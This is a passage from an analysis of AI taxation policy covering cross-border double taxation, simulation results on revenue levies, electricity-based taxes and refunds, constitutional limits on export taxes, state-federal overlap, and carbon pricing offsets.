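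If two countries use different rules for where a sale is taxed, they can tax the same sale twice or not at all. Suppose the United States taxes by the computer's location and Germany by the customer's, both at 10 percent. A $100 sale from Virginia to Berlin would be taxed in both countries, for a total of $20, while a sale from Frankfurt to New York would not be taxed in either. Korinek and Lockwood therefore want the leading AI countries to agree on common rules.

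For countries that import AI, Wossnig's simulation supports a tax based on the customer's location. In the simulation, a 10 percent levy on AI revenue raises 3.7 percent of output whether most of the computers are at home or abroad. That result follows from how the simulation defines the tax, so it mainly confirms that such a levy gives companies no built-in reason to move data centers. Companies can still avoid it through their accounts. When a foreign owner can easily record its earnings in a low-tax country, revenue from a combination of taxes falls from about 7.6 to 5.3 percent of output. A tax based on the customer's location therefore also needs rules on where companies record their sales.

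The simulation suggests that a country that imports AI can't rely on taxing its own companies' profits, because most of the markup leaves the country as a license fee. A 15 percent tax on robots raises only 1.5 percent of output, since it doesn't apply to that fee. Wossnig concludes that taxes on compute and tokens largely wouldn't reach it either, but the main comparison includes neither tax. A token tax set as a percentage of the customer's bill would cover the markup and work much like the revenue levy.

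Electricity and chip taxes are harder to adjust at the border. To refund the tax on an exported service, the government would have to know how much electricity went into it, which depends on the chip and the model. At the speeds used earlier, a million tokens take 0.13 kilowatt-hours on an H100 and 0.045 on a B200, so a refund based on the H100 would pay B200 owners almost three times the tax they owed. With a tax of 1 cent per kilowatt-hour, the refund on a million tokens would be about a tenth of a cent, on a sale that might be worth $10. The paperwork would cost more than the distortion it prevented unless the tax were much larger.

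The US Constitution bars Congress from taxing exported goods, so an export fee on AI chips, one of the 34 options Ramzanali lists, could face a legal challenge. It is unclear whether the ban would also protect tokens that a company sends to a foreign customer, since tokens are more like a service than a good.

Double taxation can also happen within one country. If Congress passed Salinas's bill while Virginia's tax was still in force, a Virginia data center would owe 2.1 cents per kilowatt-hour, enough to raise the rent of an H100 by about 1 percent. Congress could avoid this by letting operators subtract state taxes from the federal one. States would then have a strong reason to introduce their own taxes up to the federal rate, because these would cost their data centers nothing and bring in money that would otherwise go to the federal government. Most states did this after Congress created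 a similar credit for estate taxes in the 1920s.

Faivre and Cen also warn against charging twice for the same pollution. Suppose a data center's power comes from plants that emit 0.4 kilograms of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour and already pay $30 for each ton. The price of electricity then includes a carbon charge of about 1.2 cents per kilowatt-hour. To apply the IMF economists' climate rate of 3.2 cents, a government should add only the remaining 2 cents.
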